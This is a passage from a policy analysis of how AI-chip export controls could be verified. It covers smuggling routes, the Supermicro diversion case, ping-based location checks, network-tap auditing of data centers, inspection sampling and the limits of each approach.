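NVIDIA often doesn't sell directly to the company that ends up using its chips. Feldgoise explained to Tavenner that an accelerator may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The table shows one server's path along that route.

| Who has the server | What they do | How a retrofit could fail |
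|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Supplies accelerators to server makers | No record links the accelerator to the control that somebody fits later |
| Server manufacturer | Builds and ships the server | Staff skip some orders or register the wrong serial number |
| Distributor | Stores the server and forwards it | The server has no power, so the control can't report |
| Reseller | Repacks the server and sells it on | Workers remove the control and keep it running somewhere else |
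| End user | Installs and runs the server | The control never goes online, or a standard part replaces it |

A control fitted at the factory has to stay intact under every later owner. Fitting it at the final site avoids this problem, but a smuggled server never reaches the site where the control would be fitted. Avellar notes that timing-based location checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler is most likely to move them.

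Removable controls can work during shipping if the smuggler doesn't know about them. *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report reprinted by Harapan Daily, describes how US authorities secretly put trackers into selected shipments they considered likely to be diverted. The authorities use the trackers to build cases against particular people. Anybody who found a tracker could throw it away, so its value depends on smugglers not knowing which crates to search. A mandatory retrofit lacks this advantage because smugglers would know from the law to look for it.

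### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The account below is the prosecutors', from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

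A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers as though it would use them itself. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents so that Supermicro would approve the orders. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Company-1's purchases were diverted.

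Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real machines. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded them loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

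Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro told The Stack that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls.

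Taiwan also indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If the charges in both countries are true, some of the people best placed to install a control and register it correctly were working for the smugglers.

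### Identity on a removable part

A smuggler can make one device pass for another by moving its serial-number sticker. A management module or network card with its own cryptographic key is much harder to copy than a sticker, but just as easy to move.

Suppose a regulator requires every exported server to carry a module that signs a daily message and answers location checks. A smuggler takes the modules out of 1,000 servers in Malaysia, sends the servers to China, and plugs the modules into 1,000 cheap machines in a rented room. Every signature is genuine, and the location is correct because the modules are still in Malaysia. At 1,000 dollars each, the decoy machines cost 1 million dollars. Epoch AI counts roughly 80,000 accelerators in the 2.5 billion dollar Supermicro case, which implies about 250,000 dollars for a server with eight of them. The 1,000 smuggled servers would then be worth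 250 million dollars, and the decoys would add 0.4 percent to that.

The module might also report temperatures and a parts list, which would look odd coming from an empty machine. A smuggler would have to fake those readings too, which makes the deception somewhat harder. A better defense is for the verifier to demand a signature from the accelerator itself, made with a key inside the chip, because a non-working replica can't produce one.

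The same applies to inspections. If half the machines in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who switched on seven at random would find at least one dummy 99 percent of the time. If one in ten were dummies, the inspector would have to switch on 44 to have the same chance. A warehouse may lack the power to start a large server, and an owner can always say that the equipment is waiting for installation. Because checking the stickers proves very little, the inspector should then record the servers as unverified and return once they are running.

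### How many accelerators reach China

Three research groups have published estimates that Epoch AI compares. All three give wide ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure (chips) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

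Because newer chips are faster, Epoch AI also converts its figure into the equivalent number of H100s. That gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. These numbers exclude accelerators abroad that Chinese companies rent.

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It first added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. It then estimated how many vendors sell smuggled chips in China and how many each one sells. The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model of vendors, so the agreement between the research groups is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Epoch AI's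 largest uncertainty is the share of diversion that is discovered. It assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a central value of 25 percent based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

In *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), the research group C4ADS used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify purchases by universities, transshipment through Southeast Asia, and a network of companies behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Epoch AI gives the same import figure for Megaspeed. It reports that the company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators while NVIDIA counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, though this gap doesn't prove smuggling.

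NVIDIA used to play the problem down. Marketplace (2025) reported in August 2025 that the company considered building big data centers on stolen chips neither technically nor economically feasible. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgment that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Senators also asked about NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). It is now hard to argue that large-scale smuggling is hypothetical,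 although Huang's admission doesn't narrow the estimates.

### Timing a signal

Ping-based location verification uses the time a message takes to estimate how far away an accelerator is. A "ping" is a short message that asks for an immediate reply. The procedure that *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, recommends runs roughly like this:

1. The verifier sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known places in several countries.
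2. The landmarks time messages to each other, to learn how fast traffic usually travels on the routes between them.
3. A landmark sends the accelerator a fresh random number.
4. The accelerator signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
5. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
6. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the verifier compares the result with the place where the owner registered the accelerator.

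The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a reply takes 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the accelerator is at most 400 kilometers away.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of an accelerator that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip were actually in Shenzhen, its reply to a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber and more than 17 even by a perfectly straight radio link. If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip that signed it is not in Shenzhen. An owner can use a relay to make the reply seem to come from Singapore, but the detour makes it arrive later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for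 AI Chips* therefore rates the method as much harder to fool than satellite positioning, though less precise.

A reply that takes 40 milliseconds could come from an accelerator in Shenzhen or from one in Malaysia behind a congested connection. AI Frontiers points out that extra delay looks suspicious in itself, so an owner gains little by adding it. The method is also weaker close to a border. A 2-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi shows only that the accelerator is within 200 kilometers, and part of China is that close.

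The method is only partly a retrofit because the private key that identifies the chip sits on the accelerator, although the landmarks and software can be added after the sale. AI Frontiers notes that the accelerators would need a firmware update. If the key were on a network card, the smuggler would leave the card in Malaysia, and the landmark would measure the distance to the card rather than to the smuggled accelerator. Unplugging a card takes minutes, whereas extracting an on-chip key, the attack that worries Tee and Happel, takes skilled work on each chip.

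The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the server off the internet. The check works by timing the server's replies, so in practice it will often get no reply instead of showing that the server is in China.

### What CSET's study found

In a CSET comparison of location checks, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen found that only physical inspections and pings met all four of their criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, satellite positioning, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

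Owners can stage video checks, as Avellar points out, which helps explain the security failures. But the Supermicro dummies were set out for people who came in person, so physical inspections should count as secure only if the inspectors test the hardware.

The cost simulations also favored pings, and CSET concludes that a ping system with a small number of physical inspections would probably work best.

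Each of the more than 10 million scenarios is a set of assumptions rather than a field trial, so the simulation can't establish how many smugglers would keep their servers offline or extract a key. Cost per detected chip also leaves out what happens after detection, and a chip found missing in Malaysia may already be running in China. The recommendation to the Bureau of Industry and Security, to start by accepting any method that meets all four criteria, seems sensible because it leaves room for a better method later.

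### 298 silent servers

Suppose a verifier expects regular replies from 10,000 exported servers, and smugglers have diverted 100 of them and keep them offline. Of the remaining 9,900, 2 percent, or 198, are silent for ordinary reasons such as repairs, network faults or a move between buildings. The verifier then has 298 alarms, about a third of which come from diverted servers.

About one in three flagged servers would be diverted, compared with one in a hundred servers picked at random. That is still far too inaccurate for automatic punishment, which would hit about two legitimate servers for every diverted one. The verifier has to narrow the list first, and there are inexpensive ways to do so.

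One way to narrow the list is to ask owners to bring the silent servers back online and then wait. If half of the 198 ordinary silences end each week, about 12 remain after four weeks, leaving a list of 112 servers, 89 percent of them diverted. Waiting makes little difference to how much hardware is recovered, because the diverted servers have probably left the country already, but the smuggler could divert more during the four weeks. The seller should therefore hold the customer's next order until the wait is over.

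Another option is to group alarms by customer. Suppose the 10,000 servers belong to 40 customers with 250 each, and all 100 diverted servers went through one of them, a front company. An honest customer would have about 5 silent servers, and the chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 5,000 if faults are independent. The front company would have over 100. Faults are sometimes shared, since one cut cable can silence a whole building, but a phone call and a second check a few days later should identify those cases. A smuggler who knew about the grouping would spread the missing servers over many buyers, which requires more companies, more false documents and more people who might talk.

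An alarm can also lead investigators to cases that the control never flagged. Epoch AI observes that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier transactions. An investigator who confirms one diverted server can look up who ordered it, who repacked it and what else those people bought, including servers sold before anyone fitted a control.

These figures assume that every diverted server stops responding. If smugglers left working decoys in place of 60 of the 100, the verifier would have 238 alarms, 40 of them (17 percent) real. The 60 servers replaced by decoys would look compliant, so the result depends heavily on how hard it is to separate the identity from the accelerator.

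### Established resellers and shell companies

The profit from smuggling roughly determines how much a control must cost the smuggler to deter a sale. Epoch AI lists one broker's sale of 4,800 accelerators, worth 180 million dollars at the manufacturer's price, for about 230 million. Another broker sold roughly 2,000, worth 50 million, for 103 million. The markups come to about 10,000 and 26,000 dollars per accelerator, before shipping and other expenses. Removing a loose control costs about 100 dollars per server, which barely reduces the profit on either sale. An enclosure that cost 5,000 dollars per accelerator to open would take about half of the smaller markup and a fifth of the larger one. Only a binding that left the accelerator unusable could lower the resale price itself.

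A large reseller has other things to lose, including its supply of new chips, its bank credit and its legitimate customers. Under the deterrence condition, a modest chance of detection is therefore enough to deter it. It can also require its own customers to keep the controls on and explain missing reports. A removable retrofit is worth having to deter large resellers, provided that somebody reads the reports.

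The Supermicro case suggests that individuals inside a respectable reseller may value the next order more than the company's future. Supermicro had a great deal to lose, but prosecutors say its own co-founder helped deceive its compliance team to drive sales. Unlike a company fine, prison punishes those individuals personally, and the conspiracy charges carry maximum terms of 20, 5 and 5 years. But CNAS (2025) notes that China's long history of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, and a long sentence deters little if people don't expect to face it.

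A shell company has almost nothing for a court to take, and its owners can ignore an alarm because they never planned to buy from the same seller under that name again. They do need the next delivery, so the seller's best tool is to withhold it. If the seller limited a new customer to 50 million dollars' worth of servers until those servers had answered from their registered site, a shell could divert about that much before the missing answers became obvious. According to the prosecutors, ten times that amount went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

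This would slow honest newcomers, who might wait weeks for each batch while they install the previous one. Large orders also call for checks that need no device on the server. About 80,000 accelerators would fill 10,000 servers, which would need 100 to 145 megawatts at 10 to 14.5 kilowatts each. A buyer of that size should be able to show a building and an electricity contract. Prosecutors allege, in the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying.

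### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA already has software that could supply some of the replies. It confirmed to Reuters that data from its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, announced in December 2025, could indicate which country a chip is in. It would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

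While the service is optional, it affects smugglers very little, since they won't install it. It would matter more if sellers made enrollment a condition of delivery, warranty or spare parts, because honest buyers would then have a reason to enroll and a server that didn't report would stand out. Even then, the service could check a chip's identity and state on the Blackwell generation but not on the older Hopper generation. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the computing hardware smuggled in 2025 was Blackwell. In 2024, most of it was Hopper.

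The Chip Security Act would replace the voluntary approach with a requirement, but as of December 5, 2026, it is still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and lawmakers are negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which almost always becomes law. Rehman expected the final text in December. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

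Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanisms would have to use techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which favors software updates and inspections over redesigned chips. The rule would cover accelerators already abroad only when they were re-exported or transferred, and it could not reach the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China.

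The law's effect would depend on which mechanism the department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include facility inspections, company statements and pings. Company statements would be the weakest, since the Supermicro defendants allegedly produced false documents for years. Pings signed by the accelerator would be the strongest of the three against dummy servers.

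Supporters argue that the law would require little. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill rules out any requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing, which would stop a chip from working in the wrong place. This addresses a common fear about the bill, but it also means the law would require evidence without any enforcement in the hardware, so a smuggled accelerator would keep working. Feldgoise told Marketplace that trackers built into the chips or their software might deter smugglers, which is plausible for those who expect to do business again.

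In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm the remark. Some NVIDIA customers already run its location-reporting software, however, so the claim of infeasibility looks weak for location pings from recent chips in ordinary data centers.

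Loss of trust is a more serious objection. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the question of whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology with embedded controls. Chinese authorities have already summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors. If customers turned away, foreign chipmakers could gain. John Villasenor, an engineering and law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is American leadership in AI. Nobody has measured how many sales would be lost. Supporters reply that the location data would stay with the companies, and that a ping reveals only a rough distance and nothing about the customer's work.

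Mandates would also burden honest owners with false alarms. In the example of 10,000 servers, 198 lawful machines are silent at any one time, and each needs an explanation. The burden depends mostly on the first response to an alarm. An automatic email and a few days to reconnect would be a minor inconvenience, whereas an immediate halt to deliveries could delay a lawful customer's data center by weeks over a broken network switch.

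## Data-center owners who mean to cheat

An owner that keeps every server in its registered building can pass any location check while breaking rules about how it uses the servers. It claims to comply and could lose customers and suppliers if caught, so it needs to keep the cheating secret. It can cheat in three ways, and retrofits are far more useful against one of them, hidden work, than against the other two.

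| Form of cheating | Example | Retrofits that bear on it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden work on declared servers | A developer trains an unreported model on machines the regulator has on its list | Network taps, backed by power meters and seals | Work whose results never leave the building |
| Undeclared servers | The developer trains the model on machines nobody reported | Almost none; a meter on a whole site may pick up a large extra load | Everything at an unlisted site |
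| Lawful-looking rental | A provider rents declared machines to a customer whom export rules bar | None directly; usage records may give leads | Who the customer really is |

### The Volkswagen precedent

Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind. Volkswagen's engine software detected official laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars with portable instruments on board, and in September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles carried the software.

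Volkswagen had far more to lose than the exposed firm in the worked example, and it still cheated for years, presumably because the people involved thought they were unlikely to be caught. Dozens of employees took part, yet outsiders with their own instruments were the first to raise the alarm publicly. A data-center regulator should encourage whistleblowers but not count on one coming forward.

The scheme worked because the software could detect when a test was under way. The strongest retrofit proposal for data centers removes that advantage by recording everything first and letting the verifier choose later which parts to check.

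### Record first, check later

Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, describes the whole system. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed, in a paper published by an AI governance group at Oxford in April 2026, would do the recording at the data center's edge. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The check would run like this:

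1. The question enters the data center, and the answer leaves it, through a tapped cable.
2. The tap hashes each group of data packets, without any information about what the packets contain.
3. The hashes go to both the verifier and the owner. The owner recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is sending out nothing else.
4. The owner keeps the readable data, called the plaintext, and a list describing what each stretch of traffic was.
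5. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the owner to produce the data behind them.
6. The owner feeds that data into an isolated group of computers inside its own building, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
7. These computers check the data against the hashes, run the computation again and compare the results.

The verifier never receives the plaintext. If everything matches, the only thing that leaves the isolated computers is a confirmation for the challenged hashes.

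Neither the owner nor the verifier has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya proposes at least three sets of checking computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The sets are built from different parts and run different software, and no result leaves until they agree. A fast but untrusted accelerator can do the heavy computing. Nobody gives it the answer the owner claimed, so it can produce the right output only by doing the work.

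Hidden work becomes difficult for two reasons. Its results have to leave through a tapped cable, and somebody may later ask the owner to explain them. Checking the declared work also shows how much of the servers' time it accounts for. If re-runs showed that the declared jobs would occupy only 80,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators, the owner would have to explain the other 20,000. If it said they were idle, a power meter should show whether that was true. Assuming again that idle servers use a quarter of full power, 20,000 idle accelerators would draw about 27 megawatts less than busy ones, around 15 percent of the site's maximum load.

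A verifier can also re-examine today's hashes in two years with better software, so an owner would have to guess now which patterns that software will find.

The gateway is much weaker on training because it covers the links to the outside world, while the accelerators in a training run exchange most of their data inside the cluster. Cankaya thinks taps for ordinary chatbot use could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators, but a training run needs a perimeter as large as the run itself or taps on the much faster internal links. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey from November, notes that a recent blueprint for checking frontier training still lists full-speed network taps among its open problems. The survey found no published design that fingerprints, in transit, the blocks of numbers the accelerators exchange.

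### Prototype results and the cost target

The system exists as a design with some tested parts. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in Python at about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators answering customers would send out around 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. The gap is less alarming than it looks because other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and hashing 410 gigabits a second would take about 13 percent of the circuitry on a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000. Nobody has shown all the parts working together while a determined owner tries to defeat them.

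The re-run step has been tested more directly. Rounding errors in AI calculations depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the outputs of language models bit for bit by emulating several kinds of NVIDIA accelerator in software. The auditor didn't need the same hardware as the owner, but did need to know the chip model, the software versions, the exact model, how the owner had spread the work across chips, and how many requests each chip was processing at once. Only that last number changes from moment to moment. The demonstration used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and Cankaya had not optimized the emulator for speed.

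If a re-run only has to match the original approximately, unchecked information can pass through in the tolerated differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). For 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it was the largest gap they found in their own design, and exact re-runs would mostly close it.

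Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The Supermicro case implied a price of about 250,000 dollars for an eight-accelerator server, so the ideal would be less than 2,500 dollars a server. Storage could use up most of that. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner with 100,000 accelerators would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of plaintext for a year, on disks costing some 22.5 million euros. That is around 0.8 percent of the price of the servers, not counting the taps. The estimate assumes that every token is sent in its own 200-byte wrapper. Sending ten tokens at a time would cut the cost of the disks to roughly an eighth. Cankaya and colleagues recommend doing so anyway, because it also stops the verifier from guessing short messages from their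 hashes.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for the isolated computers. Such a proof lets someone verify that a computation produced a given output without seeing the private data. Published software takes 803 seconds on one older accelerator to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many accelerators for the same assurance.

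### Guards, cameras and inspections

All of this depends on the taps covering every route in and out, which can't be checked using the taps themselves. Cankaya therefore requires physical security for the whole system to work. Seals, signing keys and chip fingerprints are extra layers, since Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a very capable opponent when left unguarded.

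The working paper calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also take random samples of the optical parts, check who made each device, and examine any seals. Data centers typically have cameras already, so part of the monitoring would involve giving the verifier footage it can trust.

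Guards are a large fixed cost, so they are proportionally more expensive at small sites. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. If a site needs two posts and each guard costs $100,000 a year, the annual bill is $1 million. That is 0.03 percent of the price of the 12,500 servers at the largest sites, but about 1.6 percent for a cluster of 256 servers, where guards alone would reach the 10 percent limit in six or seven years. A regulator might reasonably require guards at the largest sites and rely on surprise visits elsewhere, though it would know less about the smaller sites.

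### How many servers to inspect

Suppose an owner declares 10,000 servers and inspectors choose 300 at random to examine closely. If the owner has tampered with a share *p* of the servers and inspectors always recognize tampering, the formula for the gateway's random challenges gives a 1 − (1 − *p*)^300 chance of finding at least one tampered server.

| Servers interfered with | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Chance if inspectors recognize only half |
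|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 percent) | 95% | 78% |
| 10 (0.1 percent) | 26% | 14% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten servers, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000. If the share of affected servers is the same, 300 random inspections give almost the same assurance about a fleet of a million servers as about one of 10,000.

Whether 26 percent is good enough depends on what ten servers can do. If their 80 accelerators were H100s, they would need about four years at full theoretical speed to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. A hundred servers would need about five months. A sample of 300 is therefore well suited to catching interference on the scale of a large training run, but it is a poor guarantee against smaller jobs, such as adapting a finished model to a forbidden purpose.

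Repeating the inspections makes detection more likely. If the ten servers stay as they are and inspectors draw a fresh sample of 300 every month, the chance of finding at least one within a year is about 97 percent. The owner must not learn in advance which servers will be inspected. If the owner can't produce a server that inspectors choose, that should also count against the owner. Petrie and Aarne expect a cheating company to interfere with so few devices that it could pass them off as lost.

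The same results would deter some owners and not others. The exposed firm would give up at a 16 percent chance of detection, so even the weaker result would deter it, while the disposable shell company would give up only at 86 percent.

### Servers that nobody declared

Inspectors draw their 300 servers from the declared list. If the owner has another 500 undeclared servers elsewhere, inspectors have no chance of finding them this way, even if they examine all 10,000 declared servers.

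If the 500 undeclared machines stood in the same building, a meter on its electricity supply might help a little. They would add about 7 megawatts to the 145 drawn by the declared machines, and that 5 percent increase could pass for ordinary variation in load. Baker and colleagues suggest adopting a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a nuclear facility against its design information. Similar checks could confirm that a data center has no hidden rooms.

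At a separate site, the job is to find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten show how quickly this gets harder as the site shrinks:

- **10,000 H100s** need large cooling equipment that looks odd next to such a small building.
- **1,000 H100s** can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- **100 H100s** fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The limit of about 10 megawatts for satellites comes from an automated image classifier that, in a test, found every data center above that size and missed every one below it. The test included few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 H100s, small enough for satellites to miss, could still reach 10^25 operations in about four months at full theoretical speed. If an owner actively hides a facility, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000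 H100s could go undetected.

People and paperwork would probably reveal more than sensors at these sizes. A data center needs many specialized components besides accelerators, so suppliers' records could reveal an undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds interviews, whistleblowers and analysis of the power grid, where 100,000 H100s would appear as a load of about 130 megawatts. Comparing the owner's list with sales records, as in the acceptance test, may be the cheapest check, but it can't reveal servers sold without a record.

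### Rental to a restricted customer

In the third form, the servers are on the list, the taps work and the job may be ordinary, but the customer shouldn't have access. A re-run can confirm that the servers trained the model the owner described, but it doesn't show who paid for it.

The gateway is particularly unsuited to this question because it hashes the contents of messages but not connection details such as network addresses, and it deliberately scrambles some of those details so that nobody can hide signals in them. Customer names might still appear in the contents, but the name on an account does not prove who controls the account. Ansari describes checks that do address identity, which require a provider to establish who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing for.

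US law has only recently begun to cover this. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Josh Gottheimer as saying that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce. That could help an honest provider that has doubts about a customer, but an owner who knowingly rents to a barred company won't volunteer a report.

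The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access puts some large overseas providers' future chip supplies at risk. This threat probably deters a provider that wants next year's accelerators better than any device on the server would. Usage records can still help an investigator who already suspects a customer, for instance by showing that the customer's computing use doesn't fit its stated business.

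### Malice or malfunction

Hardware often behaves oddly even in an honest data center. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The problem of telling accidents from tampering would therefore come up every day. Cankaya and colleagues cite the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

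The working paper separates three ways in which an audit can fail, and each calls for a different response.

If the owner can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, Cankaya counts that as an outright failure by the owner. This seems fair only if the owner had a reasonable way to avoid it. The 1,260 petabytes would fill 45,000 disks. If 1 percent of disks failed in a year and the owner had no second copy, it would lose about 1 percent of its records, and 300 random challenges would have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one lost record. An agreement should therefore require backups, and the cost estimate should include them.

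If the re-run gives a different output, the owner may have misreported its settings, something may have broken, or the work may not have been what the owner claimed. Exact re-runs can also help find the cause, because rounding errors are characteristic of the hardware and software that produced them. An auditor could repeat the calculation with other plausible settings. If an old software version reproduces the output exactly, the most likely explanation is a clerical error.

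**If the checking computers disagree with each other**, that is no particular reason to suspect the owner, since the fault may lie in the verifier's own machine. Cankaya also wants a limit on such faults, because a dishonest verifier could trigger them on purpose to leak a little information each time.

Faked interruptions are easier to detect from patterns over time than from single events. If failures are independent and average 96 a day, the daily count will usually stay within about 20 of that, so an owner could pass off 20 extra interruptions in one day as bad luck. Over a month, the expected total is 2,880 and the normal variation is only about 110, or 4 percent. An owner who kept adding 20 a day would add 600, which would stand out clearly. Real failures aren't always independent, since one bad batch of parts can cause a cluster of them, but genuine faults also tend to recur on particular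 machines and stop when somebody replaces the part.

Cankaya proposes escalating investigations, which could start with a second re-run and a larger sample from the same servers, then move to laboratory tests of the suspect part, interviews and a full inspection. An owner with an innocent explanation has good reason to cooperate, because each step is likely to clear the owner.

### When inspectors leave or the law cannot reach

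If the owner expels the inspectors, the assurance ends that day. Hashes may keep arriving, but without guards the verifier no longer knows whether the taps still cover every cable, so it should treat later reports as unverified. Earlier hashes keep some value because the owner can't rewrite that part of the record, and inspectors who return could still challenge it if the owner has kept the plaintext.

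At that point the owner is refusing openly, and the chance of detection, which the whole design was built to raise, is close to 100 percent. Deterrence now depends mainly on how quickly somebody responds and what the owner can do in the meantime. Taps don't block anything, so all 10,000 servers keep running. If they hold 80,000 H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 35 hours at full theoretical speed, and in a few days in practice. A response that began a month later would come too late to prevent a run of that size.

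Only a control that the accelerators depend on would slow the owner down, such as firmware that needs fresh authorization every week.

An owner beyond the reach of the law can be hard to deter even if it allows inspections. The exposed firm in the earlier example stands to gain 20 million dollars and would spend 1 million on defeating the control. If no court can fine it or confiscate its profits, and its only loss if caught is the 25 million it would lose when a supplier refuses to sell to it, the break-even chance of detection rises from 16 percent to 76 percent. If losing the supplier costs it less than 19 million, even certain detection won't deter it. The taps, guards and sampling are the same whether or not the law can reach the owner, so before paying for them a regulator should find out what it could take away from this owner and whether the supplier would agree to stop selling to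 it.

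## Host states that seize a facility

An owner who expels inspectors still has to deal with the local police, but a host state commands them. If a government seizes a data center on its own territory, no local court or electricity company will make it return the servers, and the operator's staff must cooperate or leave.

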